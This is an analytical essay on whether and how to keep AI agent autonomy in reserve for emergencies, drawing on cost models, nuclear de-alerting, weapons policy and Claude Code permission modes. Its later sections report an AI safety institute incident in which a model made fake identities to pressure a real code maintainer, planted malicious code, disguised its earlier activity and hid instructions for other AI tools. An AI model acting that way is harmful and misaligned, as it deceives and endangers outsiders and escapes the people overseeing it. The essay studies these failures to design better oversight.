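The full test used 50 scenarios, ten in each of five categories, and ran each twice per model. Another AI scored how strongly the model resisted giving up its autonomy, whether or not it had good reason to resist. The virtuous versions resisted significantly more than the subordinate ones, so training seems to affect how readily a model gives up its autonomy. The test doesn't show how often commercial agents would ask for urgent exceptions.

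The versions trained to be obedient were more willing to help with harmful requests, including illegal activities. A security agent trained this way might accept shutdown readily but also obey an impostor who declared an emergency. The company would still need a check outside the model to confirm who gave the order.

Microsoft wants its models to accept shutdown. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, which would rule out bypassing an approval gate. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained on such a code should have credentials that expire on schedule, so that switching it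 off doesn't depend on its cooperation.

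## When is a reserve better than leaving autonomy on or removing it?

Expiry dates, reviewers and drills cost money. A company could avoid most of that cost by giving up its reserve and either leaving the agent's autonomy on around the clock, as QNET does with Defender, or removing it and relying on people. Which policy is cheapest depends mostly on how often emergencies happen and how often the agent does harm outside them.

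### A yearly cost comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose the company has an emergency once every two years on average, or 0.5 a year, and each one costs $10 million unless the company stops it in time. A wrongful action by the agent, such as disconnecting the payroll server for no reason, costs $2 million.

| | No autonomy | Reserve | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies not stopped in time | 60% | 25% | 10% |
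| Yearly cost of those emergencies | $3.0 million | $1.25 million | $0.5 million |
| Wrongful actions per year | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of wrongful actions | 0 | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Yearly cost of drills | 0 | $0.2 million | 0 |
| **Total per year** | **$3.0 million** | **$1.65 million** | **$2.5 million** |

With the reserve, for example, emergencies cost 0.5 × 25% × $10 million = $1.25 million a year. The reserve is the cheapest option here because it prevents more than half of the losses that would occur if people handled emergencies alone, and it takes a tenth as many wrongful actions as an agent that is always on.

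### Where the answer changes

The reserve costs $0.4 million a year in accidents and drills even if no emergency happens. If it fails in a fraction *f* of emergencies, its total annual cost in millions of dollars is 5*f* + 0.4. At *f* = 0.52, this equals the $3.0 million cost of having no autonomy. So a reserve that fails in more than 52% of emergencies is worse than none, even if it fails less often than people alone, who fail in 60%.

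Always-on autonomy costs $0.5 million a year plus $2 million for each wrongful action. This equals the reserve's $1.65 million when the agent takes about 0.58 wrongful actions a year, or roughly one every 21 months. If the agent takes fewer, the company should leave autonomy on.

The frequency of emergencies matters just as much. With *D* emergencies a year, the three policies cost 6*D* (no autonomy), 2.5*D* + 0.4 (reserve) and *D* + 2 (always on). The reserve is cheapest when emergencies happen between about once every nine years and about once a year. If they are rarer, removing autonomy is cheapest, and if they are more frequent, leaving it on is cheapest.

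A company may therefore need different policies for different actions by the same agent. It may need to disconnect a laptop every month, and a mistake does little harm, so it can leave that ability on. It may need an automatic plant shutdown only once in fifty years, which is probably too rare to justify keeping that ability ready.

### How often to test a reserve

Frequent drills find hidden faults sooner, but each drill can cause an accident, as Knight Capital's disaster-recovery test did in October 2011, months before the Power Peg losses. The best interval between drills balances the risk of undetected faults against the risk of accidents.

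By the hidden-fault formula, a reserve that develops *r* faults a year and gets a test every *T* years is broken for an average of *rT*/2 of the time. If there are *D* emergencies a year and each costs *L*, hidden faults cost *rTDL*/2 a year. If each test has a chance *k* of causing an accident that costs *C*, and the company runs 1/*T* tests a year, the tests cost *kC*/*T*. Together:

*yearly cost = rDLT/2 + kC/T*

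As *T* gets longer, the first term rises and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

*best T = √(2kC / rDL)*

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million accident, and hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.2 a year. With the same emergencies as before, the best interval between tests is √(40,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Hidden faults and test accidents would then each cost an average of $100,000 a year. The combined cost would rise from $200,000 to $520,000 with yearly tests and to about $1.05 million with weekly tests. Halving or doubling the best interval adds only $50,000, so the company doesn't need to know *k* very precisely.

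The formula gives a test interval that is slightly too short. If each test also costs $40,000 in staff time, and people would have stopped 40% of the emergencies without the agent, the best interval grows to about 0.45 years, or just over five months.

Testing also can't fix most of the reserve's failures in this example. With a test every ten weeks, hidden faults account for only 2 of the 25 percentage points, so the other 23 would have to come from slow activation or bad decisions, which need different remedies.

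Nuclear power stations face the same choice with their standby emergency systems. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* warns that frequent tests can take equipment out of service too often or wear it out, and *Including test errors in evaluating surveillance test intervals* adds that a test can itself upset a running plant. *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, by McWilliams and Martz, also includes four types of human error in its calculation. Software doesn't wear out, but human error is just as likely in a security drill.

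### What the comparison leaves out

An average cost of $2 million per wrongful action can hide a small chance of ruin. Suppose one wrongful action in 1,000 costs $3 billion. That adds $3 million to the average, so always-on autonomy now costs $5.5 million a year and the reserve costs $1.95 million. Leaving autonomy on becomes the worst option instead of the second best, even though the company would expect a $3 billion loss only once in a thousand years.

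Emergencies can have extreme costs too. If one emergency in 100 costs $1 billion, the reserve costs about $2.9 million, always-on autonomy about $3.0 million, and no autonomy about $6 million. No company has enough experience to estimate such rates well, so a strict prohibition is more sensible than a calculation for an action that could bankrupt the company.

The comparison also assumes that the reserve is as likely to fail in a large emergency as in a small one. But the worst attacks may disable the directory or network that the reserve depends on. Suppose a tenth of emergencies cost $55 million and the rest cost $5 million, so the average is still $10 million. If the reserve fails in all of the large ones and a sixth of the small ones, it still fails in 25% of emergencies overall, but its yearly cost rises to about $3.5 million. That is worse than having no autonomy, unless people also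 fail more often in the large emergencies.

Leaving autonomy on lets staff see and correct the agent's mistakes, whereas a reserve makes few mistakes to learn from. If an always-on agent starts at one wrongful action a year and staff cut that rate by a quarter each year, it falls below the break-even point after two years. But staff who leave every attack to the agent get less practice at containing attacks themselves.

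### The case for each policy

People who want a system always ready distrust anything that has to be started in an emergency. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998) compares a powered-down missile to a light bulb, which tends to fail when someone switches it on. Supporters of constant readiness might also point to USS Stark, whose gun was in stand-by when missiles hit the ship.

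People who would remove autonomy think any existing ability will eventually be used, whatever its owners intended. The Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode against aircraft but kept it installed, and within twenty years using it was normal. Knight Capital gained nothing by keeping Power Peg's code on its servers for nine years.

Supporters of a reserve can accept both points and still want to limit the time in which the agent can make mistakes. If the company has an eight-hour emergency every two years, the agent's autonomy is on for an average of four hours a year, or about 0.05% of the time. This argument depends on how reliably the barrier keeps autonomy off the rest of the time.

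### Taking nuclear missiles off alert

The analysis so far assumes that emergencies arrive at the same rate whatever the company does. But a rival may react to the policy, or to the moment when a reserve comes on. Nuclear strategists have argued about this for decades in the debate over "de-alerting", which means making missiles take longer to launch. The missiles aren't autonomous, because a person has to order the launch. But a missile on alert is armed, because it needs only that order, while a de-alerted missile is closer to installed but off.

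In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) argue for de-alerting because it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who activated the case used to order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, with only a few minutes left before the deadline for responding to an attack, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying an experiment on the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the right people.

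Bailey and Barish, writing for Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, mention the view that the system worked properly, since leaders raised their readiness and then stood down. That description is fair, but one success doesn't show how often eight minutes will be enough. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has also never officially disclosed the details.

The two sides disagree about each practical way to slow a launch:

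| Measure | Time to reverse | Objection from Bailey and Barish |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stored targets | Seconds or minutes | It adds very little delay |
| Pin open the switches that let silo missiles ignite | Hours, because crews must visit each silo | Rivals can't verify it |
| Keep submarines at sea on low alert | About a day | Crews get less practice in going to full alert |
| Store warheads away from missiles | Weeks | A few storage sites make easy targets |

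The United States and Russia chose the weakest of these measures in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. According to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile launched by accident without a target would have switched back to its wartime target. The "off" setting would therefore have failed in the kind of accident it was meant to protect against.

Stronger measures also have precedents. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US strategic bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert within days, and a week later President Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 Soviet missiles. This shows that rivals can stand forces down without a treaty, but critics worry about whether they could safely return them to alert during a crisis, which the 1991 example doesn't establish.

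### Would a crisis start a race?

Suppose two countries have taken their missiles off alert and a crisis begins. Each fears that the other will get its missiles ready first and destroy the ones that can't yet launch. Both hurry, so Bailey and Barish expect them to neglect safety procedures.

Bailey and Barish also think the United States might hesitate to re-alert because doing so would look like preparation for an attack. Any reserve could fail on demand in this way if its owner is afraid to turn on a working system, and testing the equipment won't reveal the problem.

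The US government agreed with the critics. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, it decided to keep missiles on alert, reasoning that a lower alert level could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete" (quoted by NTI, a nuclear security organisation).

The most detailed public reply is *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It points out that both countries already plan to send out more submarines and arm their bombers in a crisis, so they could have such a race today. It also argues that no sane leader could expect to win by striking first. In one example, each side has ten missiles with ten warheads each, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying any one missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives and can hit ten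 cities.

UNIDIR estimates that if Russia and the United States had taken all of their actual 2012 nuclear forces off alert, 37 Russian warheads in silos would have survived a surprise attack. Those warheads could have caused more than 115 million casualties if used against US cities.

These numbers make a deliberate first strike look very unattractive, but they depend on the missiles surviving or failing independently. An attack that cut off communications to all ten missiles could disable them together. Also, leaders who believe an attack is already on its way may not make this calculation calmly.

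UNIDIR rightly concludes that a re-alerting race lasting three months would be much better than one lasting three hours, but few of the proposed measures would take three months to reverse. Reversing UNIDIR's own first step would take days to weeks, and reversing the submarine measure would take about a day.

Much of the disagreement is about which danger the delay should prevent. False alarms like the Norwegian one last for minutes, so a delay of a few hours would give leaders time to find out the truth. Crises can last for weeks, and the same delay would do little to slow a race during one. A measure that crews can quickly reverse could therefore prevent the accident that supporters fear but not the race that critics fear.

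Another way to avoid the race is to give up the option that makes speed valuable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wants the United States to stop planning to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack. The country would keep the missiles but would then have no reason to put them back on alert in a crisis.

### Should a rival see that the system is off?

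Blair and colleagues want each side to inspect the other's measures. Later, electronic seals could report by satellite whether someone had put a missing part back into a missile. Their plan relied on arms treaties that allowed inspections, but the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons has expired, as War on the Rocks reports.

*Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* takes the opposite view, arguing under the heading "Trust And Do Not Verify" that it would be better to de-alert missiles in ways nobody can detect. A missile that can't launch quickly can't launch by mistake, whether or not anyone else knows. If rivals can see that missiles are off, they can also see them coming back on, and that could start the race.

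But a secret measure doesn't reassure the other side, which has to plan as if every missile were ready. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) writes that strategists wanted crisis preparations to be either invisible, so as not to alarm anyone, or so visible that their absence would be reassuring. He thinks the consensus was to need as few preparations as possible.

The company with the security agent has a milder version of this problem. An intruder who notices the vault releasing emergency credentials might start encrypting before the agent can act, since the release takes five minutes in the worked example. The company should therefore make activation hard to see from inside its network, which it can do because it has no rival to reassure.

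### Weapons in pieces

Some proposals go further and replace ready weapons with the ability to build or assemble them. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to a 1946 US government report. That report proposed spreading nuclear plants among several countries under international control. If one country seized its plants to make bombs, the others could do the same, so none would gain much by starting.

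The writer Jonathan Schell revived the idea in 1984 as a way to abolish nuclear weapons while keeping deterrence. In his version, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". In 1997 Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which countries would keep their weapons partly dismantled but be able to rebuild a few dozen within days or weeks.

Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, expected a world without nuclear weapons to be "nervous". Countries would keep plans for rebuilding their weapons and practise them, and each would prepare to attack the others' facilities. The first to finish a few weapons could threaten everyone else. On this view, countries that took their weapons apart would still be on alert, with factories ready to build weapons instead of missiles ready to launch.

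Schelling also warned that separate parts give an enemy more places to attack. The missile, the warhead store and the route between them all have to survive. If each independently has a 90% chance of surviving, the whole weapon has only a 73% chance. The same applies to a security agent that needs its own server, a credential vault and a staff directory before it can act.

India and Pakistan have had something close to a reserve with their nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes both as normally keeping warheads apart from launchers, which makes a quick accidental launch difficult. But in a crisis, Pakistan faces a hard choice between keeping warheads in central storage, where they are safer from threats inside the country but easier for India to hit, and moving them, which reverses both risks.

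Harald Müller, whom Ford quotes, objects to keeping such arsenals permanently because the people who maintain them would have an interest in preventing full abolition. A company could likewise struggle to retire a reserve it no longer needs if a team's jobs depend on it.

### Weapons that software can switch

Making a drone autonomous may take only a software change, whereas putting a warhead back on a missile takes time and heavy equipment. ICRAC (2018), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, considers a treaty that would ban weapons from deciding to fire but let them find, track and prioritise targets until a person gives a "go" signal. A country could convert such weapons to full autonomy by flipping a software switch.

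These weapons would be an autonomy reserve even if their owner never planned one. A single update might make thousands of drones autonomous, so a race to switch on autonomy could be over in minutes. UNIDIR's argument that a slow race is safer wouldn't apply then.

The treaty would also be hard to check. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, notes that the same drone could be a remotely controlled or an autonomous weapon, depending only on its control software. Inspectors could read that software, but the next update might make their findings out of date. There is also no agreed benchmark for when a weapon is fully autonomous, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), although many governments use definitions similar to the US one.

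ICRAC thinks a complete ban on armed vehicles without crews would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for people. But the ban would also cover remotely controlled drones. Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones, according to another Lawfare article, so neither seems likely to accept such a ban.

The same article suggests watching for weapons that react faster than a person could. This might reveal that autonomy is on, but it can't reveal a reserve, because a drone whose autonomy is off reacts at human speed. A country could also hide active autonomy by programming in a short delay.

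*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force, to confirm that no AI can operate them. A drone with its autonomy switched off should still fail this inspection, because the AI could control the weapon if someone changed the settings. The method can therefore help a country prove that it has removed autonomy, but not that it is keeping autonomy only as a reserve.

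To prove that autonomy was off, a country would probably have to remove a physical part, such as the processor that recognises targets, and store it elsewhere. Electronic seals like those Blair and colleagues proposed for missiles could then show whether anyone had put it back. Refitting thousands of processors might take days. That would give rivals time to notice, but it would also make the reserve useless against a surprise attack.

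## What does this mean for deploying the most capable AI models?

A general AI model is similar in one way to a drone that becomes autonomous through a software update. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run a company's servers, depending on the tools and permissions it is given. Its developer therefore has autonomy in reserve, even if no one planned it, and mainly has to choose what keeps that autonomy switched off.

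### Four places to hold autonomy off

The times in this table are rough estimates, except the one for a keystroke. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, change its mode that way.

| Place | What the developer does | Time to reverse | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to ask first, or to refuse certain actions | Days to months, for a new version | The model behaves differently in a long task than it did in training |
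| Tools and network | Gives the model no internet connection, credentials or way to run commands | Seconds to minutes | Someone opens a connection by mistake, or opens it too wide |
| User permissions | Makes each action wait for a person | One keystroke | People approve without reading, or turn approval off |
| Access to the model | Offers it only to chosen customers | Minutes to cut a customer off, days or weeks to vet a new one | A thief uses a customer's account, or a defender who needs the model can't get it |

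Training is a poor way to switch on autonomy in an emergency, because nobody can retrain a model while ransomware is spreading. Training is better suited to limits that should hold in every emergency, such as never deceiving outsiders. But a limit that holds in conversation may not hold forty steps into a difficult task, and the developer can't easily tell whether it will.

Tools and network access are much better suited to being switched on and off, because a vault can release a credential in seconds. User permissions can be changed just as quickly, but how well they protect depends on the judgment of the person reading the requests. Restricting access affects everything a customer does with the model, so it is too broad for switching autonomy on for a single task.

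Most of these barriers depend on the model running on servers the developer controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can recommend that such a model ask before acting, but can't enforce that default on someone else's copy or recall the copy. Whoever runs the copy chooses its tools, network access and approval rules, and can retrain it to remove any reluctance it had.

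A company can still keep a downloaded model's autonomy in reserve, using its own servers and credential vault. In an emergency, the agent can then keep working even if a supplier's cloud is down. But an attacker who downloads the same weights is unlikely to keep the model's autonomy switched off.

### Coding agents now start with autonomy on

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally stopped for approval before running commands or changing files. By March, users were approving 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and many had stopped paying close attention. They could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which was safe but took work to configure, or by turning off all checks, which was unsafe in most situations.

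Auto mode is a compromise in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. It became the default for new sessions on three subscription plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. With a recent enough version of the program, it is now the usual starting mode for everyone who works with the agent in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes:

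| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in its working folders |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Reads files, and runs commands the classifier approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks |
| Don't ask | Reads files in its working folders, uses tools approved beforehand and refuses the rest |
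| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with almost no checks |

A user can take back control during a session by pressing Shift and Tab. Claude Code never approves certain actions by itself, whatever the mode. These include using any tool the user has set to "ask" and running commands that would delete critical folders, although a user in bypass mode can turn off the prompt for those deletions. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode.

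"Don't ask" is the closest to a sensible emergency setting. If nobody is available to approve actions, the agent can carry out those authorised in advance and refuse the others instead of waiting for an answer.

OpenAI's Codex combined two of the barriers from the launch of its command-line version in April 2025. Even the most permissive mode cut off the agent's network access and let it write only in its working folder, so the network barrier remained when a user let the agent run commands without approval.

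#### How often do people let the agent run unapproved?

Anthropic's earlier usage data showed that experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions. The figures it published with the August change showed that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a command. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports these figures in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*.

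By June, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run nearly any command. Such a rule comes close to turning approval off, though the user may think of it as a small exception.

Anthropic also measured how much protection approval had been giving. It gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, midway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode stopped it 937 times (89%). Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 requests.

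Using both checks would have added little. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and people caught six of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode stopped. So the people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and a company that requires both gets much less protection than two independent checks would provide.

The testers may have been less careful than someone protecting their own files, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for. Users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

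People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, thinks this contrast gives the approval figure its meaning. For an emergency, it suggests asking the head of security one substantial question, such as whether to isolate a whole office for two hours, instead of asking 40 times whether to disconnect a laptop.

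### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Both choices were common practice, because the purpose was to find out the most a model could do.

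In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and proposed adding it to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

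Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people and hid instructions where other AI tools might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's total, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

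AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs.

#### What was activated, and by whom?

AISI's staff meant the agents to act without approval, but only to solve the challenge, so they didn't switch on a reserve by mistake. The agents' action against outsiders was inadvertent, in that no authorised person intended it.

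As at Knight Capital, people removed a barrier for a good reason without realizing everything it blocked. They allowed internet access for downloads, and the same connection gave the agent access to GitHub and its users. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt added pressure by leading the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

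The most important missing barrier was a network limit that allowed only the necessary downloads. Live monitoring could have caught the activity sooner. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. That left the training as the main barrier between the agents and the public, and when it failed, the outcome depended on whether a stranger read the code carefully.

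#### How strong was the training?

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recreated the attack in a simulation. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With all 16 notes, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

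The explicit instruction clearly helped, but a 12% failure rate is far too high if the instruction is the only barrier. If that rate held, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one attack in ten runs. An instruction in the original prompt might work better than one in a summary.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. None of the other six models exceeded 8%.

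When Mythos 5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, for example, it found email blocked and couldn't pass the check for human users when opening a GitHub account. Most newer Claude models instead reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, though they also suspected a test more often. Obstacles outside the model therefore often prevented attacks that Mythos 5's training should have prevented.

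Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI ran its tests without the cyber safeguards that come with generally available models such as Fable 5, and that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Both points should reassure ordinary users, but they are less reassuring for the selected customers who, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety classifiers.

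#### The network barrier can also fail by accident

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this accidental connection with AISI's deliberate one, but the difference doesn't help an outsider whose system a model attacks.

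Anthropic also had trouble establishing which tests had been connected to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found the fourth incident among the missed transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A much easier precaution is to try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before each test and confirm that the attempt fails.

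Monitoring an agent's written reasoning may not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look acceptable. An alarm triggered by an action, such as opening an account on an outside website, doesn't depend on how the model explains that action.

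In October, UK AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A company should apply the same standard to an emergency agent, which will have real credentials and could damage a real network.

### Withholding a capability or withholding autonomy

A developer that withholds a capability stops customers from getting the model to do something at all, while one that withholds autonomy lets the model do it but makes it wait for a person. The table shows each combination for hacking skills.

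| | Autonomy on | Autonomy off |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability available** | Mythos 5 in AISI's July test | An unfiltered model that asks before each step |
| **Capability withheld** | A public model in auto mode, with filters against hacking | The same public model in manual mode |

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who gets it. Customers need an invitation to Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. How much the model may then do without approval is a separate decision.

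The two restrictions protect against different dangers. A criminal will approve every step of an attack, so withholding autonomy does little to stop one. Limiting a capability to trusted customers does little against the model's own mistakes, which can harm those customers too. AISI's test went wrong even though AISI was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could hope for.

#### The cryptography findings

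In some cases, withholding the capability is the only sensible option. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that internet users rely on. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

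The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Requiring a model to wait for approval would do little to stop someone from developing an attack with it, because that person could approve every step. Publishing an attack method is also irreversible, whereas staff can reconnect a laptop that an agent has wrongly disconnected.

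Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the statement notes that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

They argue that testing models for this ability is worthwhile because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That seems right if defenders use the time. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how urgent the move is, so they have to rely on the companies and the government.

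### Should labs prepare autonomous systems for a crisis?

A lab could go further and prepare a system today that would act without waiting for people to approve each step, but only in a crisis. It might defend thousands of organisations' networks against an AI-run attack, or do urgent research such as finding and replacing broken cryptography.

#### The case for preparing

Attacks may move faster than people can respond. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and the agent Sysdig named JadePuffer corrected a failed login in about half a minute. A defence that waits for a person to act will not stop attacks this fast unless something else does.

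People may also remove the approvals in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared for it. Claude Code's users already start a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode during ordinary work. A lab without a plan could give the system powerful credentials that never expire and assign nobody to switch it off.

The need for speed justifies AI autonomy for only a few actions, such as disconnecting machines, blocking accounts and pausing changes. Microsoft Defender already performs these actions, choosing from a short list, so they don't require a frontier model with broad freedom to act.

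Research is slower work, and review is seldom the main delay. Suppose replacing the broken cryptography in a large company's software takes 10,000 changes, and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. That is about 1,667 hours, or just over four weeks for ten reviewers. The company could add reviewers rather than skip review. Reviewers who see a thousand changes each will tire, as Anthropic's testers did, so they should focus on the overall plan and the riskiest changes and leave routine ones to automated tests.

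#### The case against preparing

The system's first real use would come under great pressure and after little testing. Drills can't reproduce a crisis that affects thousands of networks, and a model may recognise a drill. Even AISI's staff, whose job is to test dangerous capabilities, didn't anticipate how far Mythos 5 would go.

A lab can reduce this risk by using the system in small incidents first. It could also adopt a rule that lets the agent act on more machines in an emergency, but only using kinds of action it has already performed in a real incident. This rule could block the best response to an unprecedented attack, which may be something nobody has tried.

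Keeping autonomy ready may also make labs more likely to use it. Patriot's automatic mode went from forbidden to normal within twenty years, and Claude Code's auto mode went from an option in March 2026 to the default in August. A lab under commercial pressure could call a competitor's new model an emergency. Rivals that learn of one lab's emergency system may also prepare their own.

Supporters of preparation can reply that the option already exists, because changing a few settings is enough to let a general model act alone. On this view, a lab that refuses to prepare will still be tempted to use the option, but won't have safeguards in place. Expanding autonomy is also not always a mistake. Anthropic had evidence that auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than people did.

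The reply works better for research than for defence. A lab that already runs research agents could remove their approval requirements in an afternoon. But to defend thousands of outside networks, it would need credentials for each one and a connection to it, so a lab that didn't set these up in advance would give up the option.

However, defence is also where speed matters most. The best compromise is probably for each organisation to pre-authorise a few reversible actions on its own network and control its own switch. A false alarm at the lab then couldn't activate thousands of agents at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how much harm a single central mistake can do.

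The case for removing a research system's checks in a crisis is much weaker. Review adds comparatively little delay, and a bad result, such as a flawed replacement for broken cryptography, could cause harm for years.

### Which lessons carry over from older systems?

Patriot and Knight Capital went wrong largely because of the barriers around the software, so their lessons apply to general models too. One lesson is that staff need to know how quickly they can stop the system. AISI could stop its agents within an hour because it controlled the machines they ran on.

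Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind, and a general model can leave behind almost anything. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on GitHub's site. Until someone removes this material, the next agent may pick up where the last one stopped, as some did in July.

Engineers of older systems could also list in advance everything the system might do. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, which its engineers tested for years. An agent that chooses from 20 commands at each of ten steps can follow about 10 trillion sequences, not counting the different emails it could write. No set of drills can cover them all. AISI's staff hadn't thought to forbid the agent from inventing people to put pressure on a stranger, and a longer list of forbidden actions might well have missed something else.

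It is more practical to limit which addresses the agent can contact, which credentials it holds, how many machines it can change, and for how long. If AISI had allowed downloads only from a few approved sites and blocked all other traffic, its agents couldn't have opened fake accounts on GitHub, even though nobody foresaw that they would try.

Limits like these also block useful actions that nobody foresaw. If intruders start spreading through the company's printers, an agent that can only disconnect laptops can't stop them, even if it works out what to do. The more tightly a company limits a general model, the less it gains from using it instead of a narrower product such as Defender.
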